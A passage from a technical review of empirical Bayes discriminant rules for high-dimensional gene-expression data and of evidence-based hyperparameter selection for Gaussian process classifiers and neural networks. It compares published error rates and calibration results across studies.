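Greenshtein and Park simulated 25 training cases per class with 10,000 or 100,000 independent, normal features. Some features differ between the classes by a fixed amount, and the rest differ not at all or only very slightly. Ouyang and Liang repeated the simulations for 10,000 features with more competing classifiers. The table gives the error rates they found when the remaining features don't differ at all. Differences are measured in standard errors of the estimated difference. The "known prior" column gives error rates calculated, using the geometry of the third section,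 for a linear rule that uses the true distribution of the differences.

| Features that differ | Known prior | Ouyang and Liang, basic | Ouyang and Liang, sparse | Greenshtein and Park | Fan and Fan's selection | Raw averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 by 1 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.121 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 by 1 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.239 | 0.089 |
| 500 by 1 | 0.149 | 0.186 | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.342 | 0.244 |
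| 100 by 2.5 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.194 |
| 40 by 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.190 |

The rules with an estimated prior beat raw averages and Fan and Fan's feature selection in every row. Logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which sets many weights to zero, ranges from 0.033 in the last row to 0.475 in the third. The regret of the basic rule is about 0.002 with 1,000 small differences but almost 0.04 with 500. Five hundred differences of one standard error barely change the distribution of 10,000 noisy values, so the data give little information about the prior.

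### Where feature selection wins

Greenshtein and Park's rule has a higher error rate than the main alternative in their simulations when signals are strong and very rare. The alternative keeps only the features that pass a cut-off and corrects their estimated differences for selection bias. When 40 of 10,000 features had a difference of 4, the alternative's error rate was 0.003, compared with 0.004 for Greenshtein and Park's rule. With 100,000 features, the error rates were 0.016 and 0.079 respectively. A linear rule using the true prior would reach about 0.006 there, so the excess error of Greenshtein and Park's rule comes from the kernel estimate, not from using a prior.

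The order reversed when the other features also had tiny differences, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error rates were 0.012 for the empirical Bayes rule and 0.016 for selection. Over 100,000 features, the tiny differences add up to a larger squared separation than the 40 strong ones, and selection discards nearly all of it.

Greenshtein and Park also tested Fan and Fan's rule, but in a version that they say selects too many features. Its error rate was 0.193 in the setting in the table's last row, where Ouyang and Liang obtained 0.010. Greenshtein and Park's results therefore make feature selection look much worse than it is.

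Ouyang and Liang also repeated Fan and Fan's simulation from the third section, in which about 90 of 4,500 features differ, with 30 cases per class and skewed, correlated noise. The sparse empirical Bayes rule had an error rate of 0.013, compared with 0.017 for Fan and Fan's selection and 0.025 for the lasso. A rule that used the same features as the sparse rule, but with their raw differences, had an error rate of 0.015, so roughly half of the improvement over Fan and Fan's selection came from choosing better features and the rest from shrinking their differences. A rule that was told which features differed had an error rate of 0.002.

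### Differences that all have the same sign

The gains are most striking when many features differ slightly. When all 10,000 features differed by 0.2 standard errors, Greenshtein and Park's rule had an error rate of 0.007, compared with 0.290 for raw averages and 0.410 for selection. The estimated prior concentrates near 0.2, so the rule gives all features similar weights and the noise averages out.

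This works only because every difference is positive. If half were +0.2 and half −0.2, the posterior means would be almost proportional to the raw differences, and even a linear rule using the known prior would have an error rate of about 0.29. In the table's second row, mixed signs would similarly raise the known-prior error from 0.026 to about 0.085, barely below that of raw averages. With 40 strong differences, it would stay at about 0.002. Real genes can be more or less active in a tumour, so the simulations with many weak differences probably overstate how much an estimated prior would help with gene expression data.

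### A separate prior for each class

Dicker and Zhao's simulations also use 25 cases per class and positive differences of equal size. The means are fixed numbers, although their rule treats them as random draws. The error rates for 10,000 features, averaged over 100 simulations, include the following:

| Class separation | Features that differ | Dicker and Zhao | Greenshtein and Park | Selection, best cut-off | Lasso discriminant | Raw averages |
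|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.097 | 0.304 | 0.194 | 0.224 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.381 | 0.440 | 0.398 | 0.453 | 0.438 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.268 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.266 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.107 | 0.186 | 0.248 | 0.430 | 0.267 |

Dicker and Zhao tuned the selection rule and the lasso discriminant on the test labels, which gave both an advantage unavailable in practice. Even so, selection only tied with their own rule when ten features carried a large separation. In that setting, with 1,000 features in total, selection was slightly ahead, with an error of 0.001 against 0.002.

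These figures come from the 2014 preprint. Dicker and Zhao's 2016 article also reports that their classifiers work well when the means are not random. But the design favours a separate prior for each class, because all the means in one class are zero.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Both groups repeated some simulations with noise from a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which produces occasional extreme values. With this noise, raw averages had a lower error rate than Dicker and Zhao's rule in five of their eight settings with 10,000 features. With 1,000 informative features and a separation of 6, the error rate of their rule rose from 0.107 to 0.403, while the error rate of raw averages rose only from 0.267 to 0.278. With 2,000 differences of one standard error, the error rate rose from 0.0003 to 0.035 for Greenshtein and Park's rule and from 0.005 to 0.015 for raw averages.

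A few extreme measurements can pull a class average far from its true mean. As with underestimated variances in the third section, a rule that assumes normal noise treats this error as a real difference, while it shrinks the small real differences towards zero. Heavy tails did less harm with 1,000 features, where Dicker and Zhao's rule still had the lowest error in four of the eight settings.

### Local and widespread correlation

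Strong correlation between neighbouring features raises error rates but doesn't remove the advantage of estimating the prior. In one of Greenshtein and Park's settings with 10,000 features, the error rates were 0.168 for their rule and 0.218 for raw averages when the correlation between neighbours was 0.9. When the correlation was 0.3, the error rates were 0.001 and 0.012.

Weak correlation across all the features raises error rates more than stronger correlation between neighbours does. In another simulation, Greenshtein and Park added a shared component to every feature, in a random amount for each. At the weakest setting, the average absolute correlation between two features was about 0.02. With 100,000 features and a mixture of strong and weak differences, their rule had an error rate of 0.266, compared with 0.148 for feature selection. With the same differences but a correlation of 0.3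 between neighbours, their rule did better, with an error rate of 0.017 compared with 0.065. Greenshtein and Park suggest that the shared component affects their rule more because the rule uses more features and so includes more of the correlations.

Dicker and Zhao tested the extreme case in which every pair of features has the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.3 and 10,000 features, the choice of prior made no difference to the error rate, which was 0.246 for their rule, Greenshtein and Park's rule and raw averages.

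### Cancer data

Dicker and Zhao also compared the rules on three sets of patients. The leukaemia data have 7,129 genes and 38 training cases from two types of the disease. The lung cancer data have 12,533 genes and 32 training cases, again of two types. In the myeloma data, the task is to predict from 33,326 genes whether a patient will survive for more than two years, with 339 training cases. The table gives the number of errors on the test patients:

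| Rule | Leukaemia (34 patients) | Lung cancer (149) | Myeloma (214) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dicker and Zhao | 5 | 1 | 89 |
| Dicker and Zhao, after screening | 4 | 1 | 49 |
| Greenshtein and Park | 3 | 1 | 108 |
| Raw averages | 6 | 1 | 88 |
| Fan and Fan's selection | 7 | 14 | 88 |
| Lasso discriminant | 8 | 3 | 59 |

The large gains seen in the simulations do not appear in the gene expression data. On the lung cancer data, Greenshtein and Park's method makes only one error, but so does a classifier that uses raw averages. The estimated prior therefore can't explain what they described as a significant improvement on two selection methods, Fan and Fan's, which makes 7 errors, and nearest shrunken centroids, which makes 11.

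The leukaemia test set is too small to rank the methods. Three errors in 34 cases are compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 24%. Ouyang and Liang's rules made two errors. Fan and Fan reported one error for their own selection rule, but Dicker and Zhao's implementation of it made seven. Error counts therefore varied as much between implementations of the same rule as between different rules.

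On the myeloma data, a classifier that predicted long survival for everyone would make only 27 errors, fewer than any method in the table. Dicker and Zhao set the class proportions in their rule to one half, although only 15% of the training patients were short-term survivors, so the rule wrongly predicts short survival for many patients. It may still rank patients usefully by risk, but the total error count doesn't measure that.

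Greenshtein and Park's best result is on prostate data with 12,600 genes. Their rule made 4 errors on 34 test cases, while shrunken centroids and Fan and Fan's selection method each made 9. Calling every test sample a tumour would also give 9 errors. Even if all 4 of the rule's errors were among the 9 made by another method, an exact test comparing the two would give a p-value of 0.06. The rule also misclassified 38 of its 102 training cases, compared with 8 and 10 for the other two methods. Greenshtein and Park point to different class proportions and less noise in the test set, which came from another experiment. They describe their approach as related to, but independent of, the one in Efron's *Empirical Bayes estimates for large-scale prediction problems* (2009), which also uses prostate data.

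### How much does correlation explain?

The screened version of Dicker and Zhao's rule tests whether correlation between genes adds to the rule's errors. Whenever two genes were highly correlated in the training data, Dicker and Zhao discarded one at random, then fitted the rule to the remaining genes. This left 2,847 genes for leukaemia, 3,632 for lung cancer and 4,069 for myeloma. The myeloma errors fell from 89 to 49. The lasso discriminant, which accounts for correlation, also did relatively well on the myeloma data. However, screening removed 88% of the myeloma genes, so part of the improvement may come from having fewer noisy features.

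Kim, Park and Park (2022) separate the two effects in *High dimensional discriminant rules with shrinkage estimators*. They estimate the covariance matrix, use it to transform the features to make them roughly uncorrelated, and then estimate the means with or without an estimated prior. They estimate the covariance matrix by two methods. The first, the graphical lasso, assumes that most pairs of features are unrelated once the other features are known. The second splits the sample in two, finds the main directions of variation in one half, and measures the variance along them in the other half.

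In their simulations, with 500 features and 50 training cases per class, the estimated prior helped when they ignored correlation or used sample splitting, but hardly helped after they applied the graphical lasso. In one setting with 20 informative features, it lowered the error rate from 0.346 to 0.301 when they ignored correlation. With the true covariance matrix, the same rule reached 0.093, so not knowing the covariance raised the error rate far more than the estimated prior lowered it.

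On real data, Kim and colleagues left out one case at a time and predicted it from the others. Each cell gives the errors with raw averages, then the range over four rules with an estimated prior:

| Data | Cases | Features | Correlation ignored | Graphical lasso | Sample splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings, alcoholism | 122 | 512 | 28; 27–28 | 24; 22–24 | 26; 24–28 |
| Breast cancer genes | 168 | 1,000 | 31; 24–31 | 31; 19–31 | 33; 31–33 |
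| Ham measurements | 214 | 431 | 50; 49–53 | 34; 33–40 | 30; 30–32 |
| Urothelial cancer | 298 | 4,792 | 111; 110–112 | 106; 104–169 | 70; 70–71 |

Correlation matters for the ham and urothelial cancer data, where sample splitting removes more than a third of the errors. But raw averages do just as well as an estimated prior once the correlation is removed, so correlation can't be the only reason the prior loses its advantage. The estimated covariance matrix may be too inaccurate, or the real differences may lack the clear split between large and zero values that makes such a prior useful.

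The breast cancer data are the exception, with 19 errors for one estimated prior and 31 for raw averages. But Kim and colleagues chose the 1,000 genes with the largest t-statistics using all the patients, including those later left out, so all these error counts are probably too low. The ham counts may also be too low, because the 214 measurements come from only 37 hams, and leaving out one measurement keeps others from the same ham in the training data. For urothelial cancer, predicting that no patient responds to treatment would give 68 errors, slightly fewer than the best rule.

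Removing correlation also takes too much computation when p is very large. *Nonparametric Mean and Variance Adaptive Classification Rule for High-Dimensional Data* therefore again treats features as independent, and estimates one prior for the mean differences and another for the variances. The paper reports good accuracy whether the distribution of the variances is symmetric or skewed in either direction. The method accounts for unequal noise across features but not for correlation between them.

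### Unreported probabilities

These comparisons count wrong labels and don't measure calibration. Greenshtein and Park's prostate results suggest how bad the calibration could be. They scale the genes so that, if the genes were independent, the scores within each class would have a standard deviation of about 5, but the axis on their histograms of the training scores runs from −500 to 1,500. The likely reason is that genes vary together, for instance because some samples give brighter readings overall.

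Converting such scores to probabilities under the independence assumption would give nearly every case a probability extremely close to 0 or 1, even though 37% of the training labels were wrong. Platt scaling could correct the overconfidence, but in the previous section it sometimes needed several hundred held-out labels to work well, and the leukaemia, lung cancer and prostate studies had only 32 to 102 training cases each.

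## Experiments with Gaussian processes and neural networks

The marginal likelihood had a simple formula in the worked example with feature means, but it has none for most classifiers. The integral of a logistic or probit likelihood against a normal prior has no closed form, and a neural network can have hundreds of thousands of weights to integrate over. Analysts therefore maximise an approximation to the marginal likelihood, and when the resulting classifier does badly, the cause may be the approximation rather than the marginal likelihood itself.

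### Approximating the evidence

Laplace's method, which replaces the posterior with a normal curve at its peak θ̂, also gives an estimate of the evidence. For p weights it is

log p(D | λ) ≈ log p(D | θ̂) + log p(θ̂ | λ) + (p/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log [p(D | θ) p(θ | λ)] at θ̂. The likelihood term measures fit, and the prior term penalises weights that the prior makes unlikely. The log-determinant measures how sharply the posterior peaks. With a single weight and a N(0, τ²) prior, the formula reduces to

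evidence ≈ p(D | θ̂) × (s/τ) × exp(−θ̂²/(2τ²))

where s is the posterior standard deviation. If the data narrow the weight's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, the ratio s/τ lowers the log evidence by 2.3.

Variational methods approximate the posterior with a convenient distribution q, usually normal, chosen to maximise the average of log p(D | θ) under q minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the prior. This objective is a lower bound on the log evidence. The gap between the two is the divergence from q to the true posterior, which changes with the hyperparameter λ. The bound can therefore peak at a value of λ whose posterior is easy to approximate, even if another value has higher evidence.

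Expectation propagation (EP) replaces each case's likelihood with a scaled normal curve. To update one curve, the algorithm removes it from the approximation and multiplies what remains by the exact likelihood of that case. It then chooses a new curve so that the full approximation has the same total, mean and variance as this product. After several passes over the data, EP estimates the evidence as the integral of the prior times all the curves. This estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. EP is harder to program than variational inference, which is why *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs* (2020) uses the variational method.

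An example with one label shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a score has a N(0, 25) prior, the link is probit, and the only label is positive. The figures below include the probability that a second label with the same score is also positive.

| Method | Evidence | Probability for the second label |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| EP | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Laplace | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Posterior peak plugged in | – | 0.97 |

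The label rules out most negative scores and leaves a skewed posterior, with its peak at 1.9 and its mean at 3.9. The Laplace approximation is a normal distribution centered at the peak, and it extends well below zero. Predictions from the point estimate are overconfident, but averaging over the Laplace approximation makes them underconfident.

Laplace's method also misestimates the evidence. By symmetry, the exact evidence for a single label is 1/2 for every prior variance, so the label contains no information about the variance. Laplace's estimate falls from 0.50 at a prior standard deviation of 1 to 0.42 at 5 and 0.28 at 50, so an analyst who maximised it would conclude that the scores are small.

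### Gaussian process classification

A Gaussian process classifier puts a prior directly on the score function f instead of on a list of weights. The scores at any set of inputs are jointly normal with mean zero, and a common choice for the covariance between the scores at x and x′ is

σ² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²))

Similar inputs therefore get similar scores. The signal variance σ² controls how large the scores are, and the length-scale ℓ controls how quickly they change with the input. These two hyperparameters take the place of λ. With n training cases, the evidence is an integral over n scores. If the approximate posterior for a new score is normal with mean μ and variance v, the probability of a positive label under the probit link is Φ(μ/√(1 + v)).

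Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared Laplace's method and EP with a sampling method that becomes exact in long runs. Sampling took up to several hours for a single pair of hyperparameters, while the two approximations took a few minutes. Kuss and Rasmussen computed the evidence on a 21 × 21 grid of hyperparameters for the Ionosphere radar data, with 200 training cases, and on a similar grid for images of handwritten 3s and 5s, with 767 training cases.

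EP matched the sampler closely on both data sets. On the Ionosphere data, any difference in log evidence was within the sampler's error, which was less than one unit. Laplace's approximation gave a log evidence surface with a different shape and a lower peak. For the digits, its highest contour was at −100, compared with −92 for EP and the sampler. The methods agreed when σ² was small. In that case, the labels are noisy, each label rules out little, and the posterior is close to normal.

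Laplace's class probabilities were underconfident, as in the one-label example. For one training digit, Laplace gave one class a probability of 18%, while EP gave it less than 0.1%, and the sampled posterior for that digit's score agreed with EP. Clarté and colleagues found the same underconfidence in the random features model when the signal was strong.

Kuss and Rasmussen then used each approximation to choose its own hyperparameters on six data sets and measured performance by tenfold cross-validation. They also tested a support vector machine (SVM), with hyperparameters chosen by cross-validation and probabilities from Platt scaling. Each cell gives the error rate in percent, followed by the information in the predictions, which is the average log probability of the correct label, in bits, minus that of a classifier that always predicts the base rate. For balanced classes, perfect predictions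 score 1.

| Data | Laplace | EP | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 8.8; 0.59 | 8.0; 0.66 | 5.7; 0.68 |
| Breast cancer | 3.2; 0.80 | 3.2; 0.81 | 3.2; 0.80 |
| Diabetes | 22.8; 0.25 | 22.6; 0.25 | 23.0; 0.23 |
| Crabs | 2.0; 0.68 | 2.0; 0.91 | 2.0; 0.05 |
| Sonar | 15.4; 0.44 | 13.9; 0.54 | 11.1; 0.57 |
| Digits, 3 or 5 | 2.3; 0.85 | 2.2; 0.90 | 2.0; 0.92 |

Laplace's method and EP have similar error rates because the predicted label depends only on the sign of μ, which both usually get right, but their probabilities can differ much more. When classifying crabs by sex, Laplace's method, EP and an SVM with Platt scaling each mislabel 4 of 200 animals. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct sex is about 0.94 with EP, 0.80 with Laplace and 0.52 with the SVM. Platt scaling fails here because the held-out cases contain too few errors to fit the curve, so the SVM is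 almost certain about some of its mistakes.

On the two data sets with full grids, hyperparameters with high evidence also gave informative test predictions, so the evidence was a good guide for these models. Kuss and Rasmussen also computed a variational-style lower bound from EP's posterior. The bound's surface looked more like Laplace's than EP's, and the hyperparameters at its peak gave worse predictions, so an analyst who has already run EP is better off maximising EP's evidence estimate than the bound.

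### Neural networks tuned on their training data

MacKay proposed Laplace's method for choosing the hyperparameters of small neural networks in the early 1990s. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) extended it to larger ones. The main obstacle is the size of the matrix H. The image classifier ResNet-20 has 268,393 weights in their version, so H has about 72 billion entries. Immer and colleagues approximate H using only first derivatives of the network's outputs, then keep just the diagonal or a compact block for each layer.

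Training alternates between updating the weights and the hyperparameters. After every few passes over the data, the algorithm recomputes the approximate evidence and takes about 100 gradient steps on the prior precisions. Different layers have separate precisions, and a ResNet can have around 400 in total. With the block version, training takes about twice as long as one ordinary run and needs no validation set.

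For images, the resulting network is a point-estimate classifier whose penalties come from the evidence, so the experiments test the choice of hyperparameters and not averaging over the posterior. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a plain convolutional network reached 80.5% accuracy with the block version, compared with 77.4% when cross-validation chose the penalty. For ResNet-20, the baseline used published settings instead of cross-validation:

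| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, augmented | ECE, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published settings | 83.7% | 0.127 | 91.4% | 0.069 |
| Evidence, diagonal | 85.8% | 0.048 | 91.2% | 0.054 |
| Evidence, blocks | 86.1% | 0.085 | 91.3% | 0.068 |

Data augmentation adds shifted, mirrored or otherwise altered copies of the training images. It removes the advantage in accuracy and most of the advantage in calibration. The comparison also lacks a temperature-scaled baseline, which would probably have reduced the ECE of the published settings with little extra computation.

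On eight small data sets from the UCI repository, tuning by evidence did about as well as cross-validation. Immer and colleagues found that averaging over the Laplace posterior often made calibration worse on these data sets. On the digits data, the cross-validated point estimate had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. The evidence-tuned network had an ECE of 0.06 with a single set of weights and 0.20 with averaging. With another approximation to H, averaging gave 87% accuracy and an ECE of 0.70. If the classifier was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 17%.

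Immer and colleagues also used the evidence to compare about 40 trained architectures on each of three image data sets. The rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and 0.69 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice at the top of the ranking. Their detailed results show what an analyst would lose by picking the network with the highest evidence:

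| Data | Accuracy of network with highest evidence | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 89.8% | 93.4% |

The network chosen for FashionMNIST has 2,296 weights, while the most accurate network has about 1.6 million. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) later used the same kind of estimate to learn which transformations of an input should leave the prediction unchanged.

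### Higher evidence, worse predictions

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, followed the setup of Immer and colleagues with 25 architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but first held the prior precision λ fixed. On CIFAR-100 at λ = 100, networks with higher evidence were more accurate. At λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, networks with higher evidence tended to be less accurate, although λ hardly affected the networks' accuracy.

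Laplace's formula explains the reversal. For each weight that the data determine well, it subtracts about half the logarithm of the prior variance. Lowering λ from 100 to 0.001 therefore reduces the log evidence by 5.8 per such weight. If one network has 10,000 more of these weights than another, its log evidence falls by about 1.15 more per training image. In Immer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, the best and worst architectures differed by only 0.8 per image.

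The two groups' results are compatible, because Immer and colleagues optimised the precisions before comparing networks. When Lotfi and colleagues did the same, the overall correlation became positive, and it was higher with a separate precision for each layer than with one for the whole network. With a single precision, the correlation among the plain convolutional networks was still negative. There is no general rule for how many precisions an analyst must optimise before trusting the ranking.

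Part of the problem is that Laplace's method approximates the evidence from the volume around one peak of the posterior, but a neural network's posterior has many. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a normally distributed observation whose mean is sin(w), where w has a uniform prior between −α and α. Widening the prior adds peaks at the same rate as it lowers the prior density, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. Laplace's estimate keeps falling because it counts only one peak.

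In a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, reordering the units gives 50! equivalent peaks. Counting them all would add about 148 to the log evidence. Leaving this term out doesn't affect the tuning of λ within one architecture, because it is the same for every λ, but it does affect comparisons between architectures.

### Exact evidence and a wrong prior

The evidence can also be misleading when there is no approximation error. Lotfi and colleagues simulated 100 noisy observations of a curve made from sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies, then compared a regression model with all nine frequencies to one with only the lowest three. The noise was normal, so the evidence could be computed exactly. The log evidence was 53.8 for the three-frequency model and 28.9 for the nine-frequency model, although the nine-frequency model contains the true curve and fitted it much better.

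Both models used the wrong prior here. They gave every coefficient a standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation was 1/k² for the k-th frequency, which is 0.012 for the ninth. The nine-frequency model therefore predicted very poorly at first and improved as data accumulated. From about 50 observations onwards, it predicted the next observation better than the other model, but its total score remained lower until there were almost 300. With the correct standard deviations, the nine-frequency model did well at every sample size.

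The log evidence is the sum of the log probabilities of each case given the earlier ones. It weights every term equally, but only the last terms resemble test performance. This does little harm if the family of priors contains the true prior, because both objectives then favour the true hyperparameter. If every prior in the family is wrong, the one that best predicts the whole sequence may not be the one that best predicts the last cases.

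The evidence also does not measure how well an averaged classifier predicts. The evidence can be written as the average fit of single draws from the posterior, minus the divergence between posterior and prior. Two posteriors can have the same average fit even if the draws from one make more varied errors, which averaging would cancel.

Some theorems link high evidence to low test loss. Lotfi and colleagues discuss PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the expected loss of a random draw from the posterior. When the log-likelihood is bounded, one such bound improves steadily as the evidence rises. However, it assumes the analyst fixed the prior before seeing the data. Comparing k priors adds log k to the penalty, and maximising over a continuous hyperparameter leaves no guarantee of this kind.

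Maximising the evidence can also overfit if the hyperparameters are flexible enough. In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network as the prior mean of a Gaussian process and chose the network's weights by maximising the evidence. The fitted mean followed the training data closely, but the predictions were confidently wrong outside the range of those data. The calculation does not average over the mean function, so the evidence does not penalise its complexity. Petrone and colleagues' normal prior collapsed for a similar reason when its centre and spread were both free.

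### The conditional marginal likelihood

Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early terms. Their conditional log marginal likelihood is

log p(y_m, …, y_n | y₁, …, y_(m−1), λ)

The first m − 1 cases turn the prior into a posterior, and the score measures how well that posterior predicts the remaining cases. The score depends on the order of the cases, so it can be averaged over several random orders. In the sine-wave example, conditioning on about 85 of the 100 observations reversed the ranking, with scores of 28.9 for nine frequencies and 11.5 for three.

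On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the conditional score correlated positively with test accuracy at both large and small values of λ. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but poorly calibrated, and the score penalizes confident mistakes. Temperature scaling brought these networks closer to the trend. An analyst who cares only about the error rate should therefore calibrate the candidates before comparing them.

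The conditional score is also easier to estimate. Random draws from a network's prior almost never fit the data, so estimating the ordinary evidence by direct sampling is hopeless. Draws from a posterior based on most of the data fit the rest reasonably well. In experiments that fitted many kernel hyperparameters with a neural network, maximising the conditional score gave better predictions than maximising the evidence when training data were scarce. The two methods converged as the training set grew.

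The method loses part of the evidence's appeal because it is close to validation on held-out cases and requires the analyst to choose m. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that maximising its criterion can still overfit, since this fits the hyperparameters to the cases being predicted.

### Cold posteriors and label noise

A wrong noise model may explain a puzzle about Bayesian neural networks. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that averaging over the posterior gave worse predictions than an ordinary trained network. They got better predictions by raising the posterior to a power 1/T, with a "temperature" T below 1. This concentrates the posterior around the best-fitting weights. If the prior and likelihood were correct and the sampling accurate, lowering the temperature could not improve predictions on average.

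Aitchison suggested in 2021 that the likelihood assumes too much label noise, because the makers of image data sets often keep only images whose labels are clear. Suppose that each of k annotators independently labels an image positive with probability σ(s), and that the image enters the data set only if they all agree. The probability that they all choose the positive label is σ(s)^k, which is the usual likelihood raised to the power k. Among the images that are kept, the probability of a positive label is

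σ(s)^k / (σ(s)^k + σ(−s)^k) = σ(ks)

With s = 1, this is 0.95 for three annotators and 0.73 for one. A model that assumes one annotator therefore overestimates the label noise.

Maximising the evidence can correct this if the noise level is one of the hyperparameters. The function σ(ks) is a proper probability for any positive k, so we can estimate k, or equivalently the scale of the scores, from the data. Maximising the evidence does not work for choosing the power k in σ(s)^k. Label probabilities are at most 1, so raising them to a higher power always lowers the integral, which is largest at a power of zero, where the data have no influence.

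Data augmentation is a competing explanation for the cold posterior effect. Altered copies of an image are not independent cases, and it is unclear how much weight the likelihood should give them. Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021 that the benefit of a cold posterior largely disappeared without augmentation. Immer and colleagues multiplied the log-likelihood by 5 in their augmented runs, a value they took from earlier work and did not estimate. Their augmented results therefore do not show whether maximizing the evidence can find the right noise level. Under either explanation, the effect comes from a fault in the assumed likelihood, which changing the prior variance may not fix.

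### Recalibrating after the fit

Even well-chosen hyperparameters can give wrong uncertainty estimates. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) studies this problem in regression on noise-free functions, where the prediction is a number with an interval around it. In one example, a Gaussian process is fitted to a standard test function at 150 points and its predictions are checked at 1,500 others. Hyperparameters chosen by maximum likelihood give accurate predictions but poorly calibrated intervals. No hyperparameter values in the family can achieve certain combinations of accuracy and calibration, so a better search would not be enough to achieve them.

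Hadji and Szabó proved in 2021 that, for one common covariance function, the probability that a credible set contains the true function can tend to zero for a large class of functions when the length-scale is chosen using the evidence. Wider sets or a modified estimate restore the coverage under further conditions.

Pion and Vazquez keep the fitted mean and correct the distribution around it. They predict each training point from the others and divide the error by its predicted standard deviation. One method builds the new predictive distribution directly from these standardised errors, while the other fits a smooth curve with adjustable width and tails to them. In the example, both improve calibration on the test points without reducing accuracy.

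With very large data sets, fitting a single number may be enough. Allison, Maciazek and Stephenson (2026), in *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, analyse predictions based on only the m nearest training points. As the data set grows with m fixed, the mean squared error tends to the noise variance times 1 + 1/m for any hyperparameters within a bounded range. For m = 100, that is 1% above the lowest possible error. To calibrate the uncertainty, they multiply all the predicted variances by one factor, which leaves the predicted means unchanged. They choose the factor so that the variances match the squared errors on held-out data.

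These results do not carry over directly to classification, where a label gives only the sign of a noisy score. The closest equivalent would be to rescale the variance v in Φ(μ/√(1 + v)), which changes the predicted probability but not the predicted label. In the one-label example, reducing Laplace's variance from 5.5 to 0.9 would give the exact probability of 0.91. But the probability cannot be more extreme than Φ(μ), so rescaling the variance cannot fully correct a classifier whose mean scores are much too small. Temperature scaling does not have this limit because it rescales the scores themselves.
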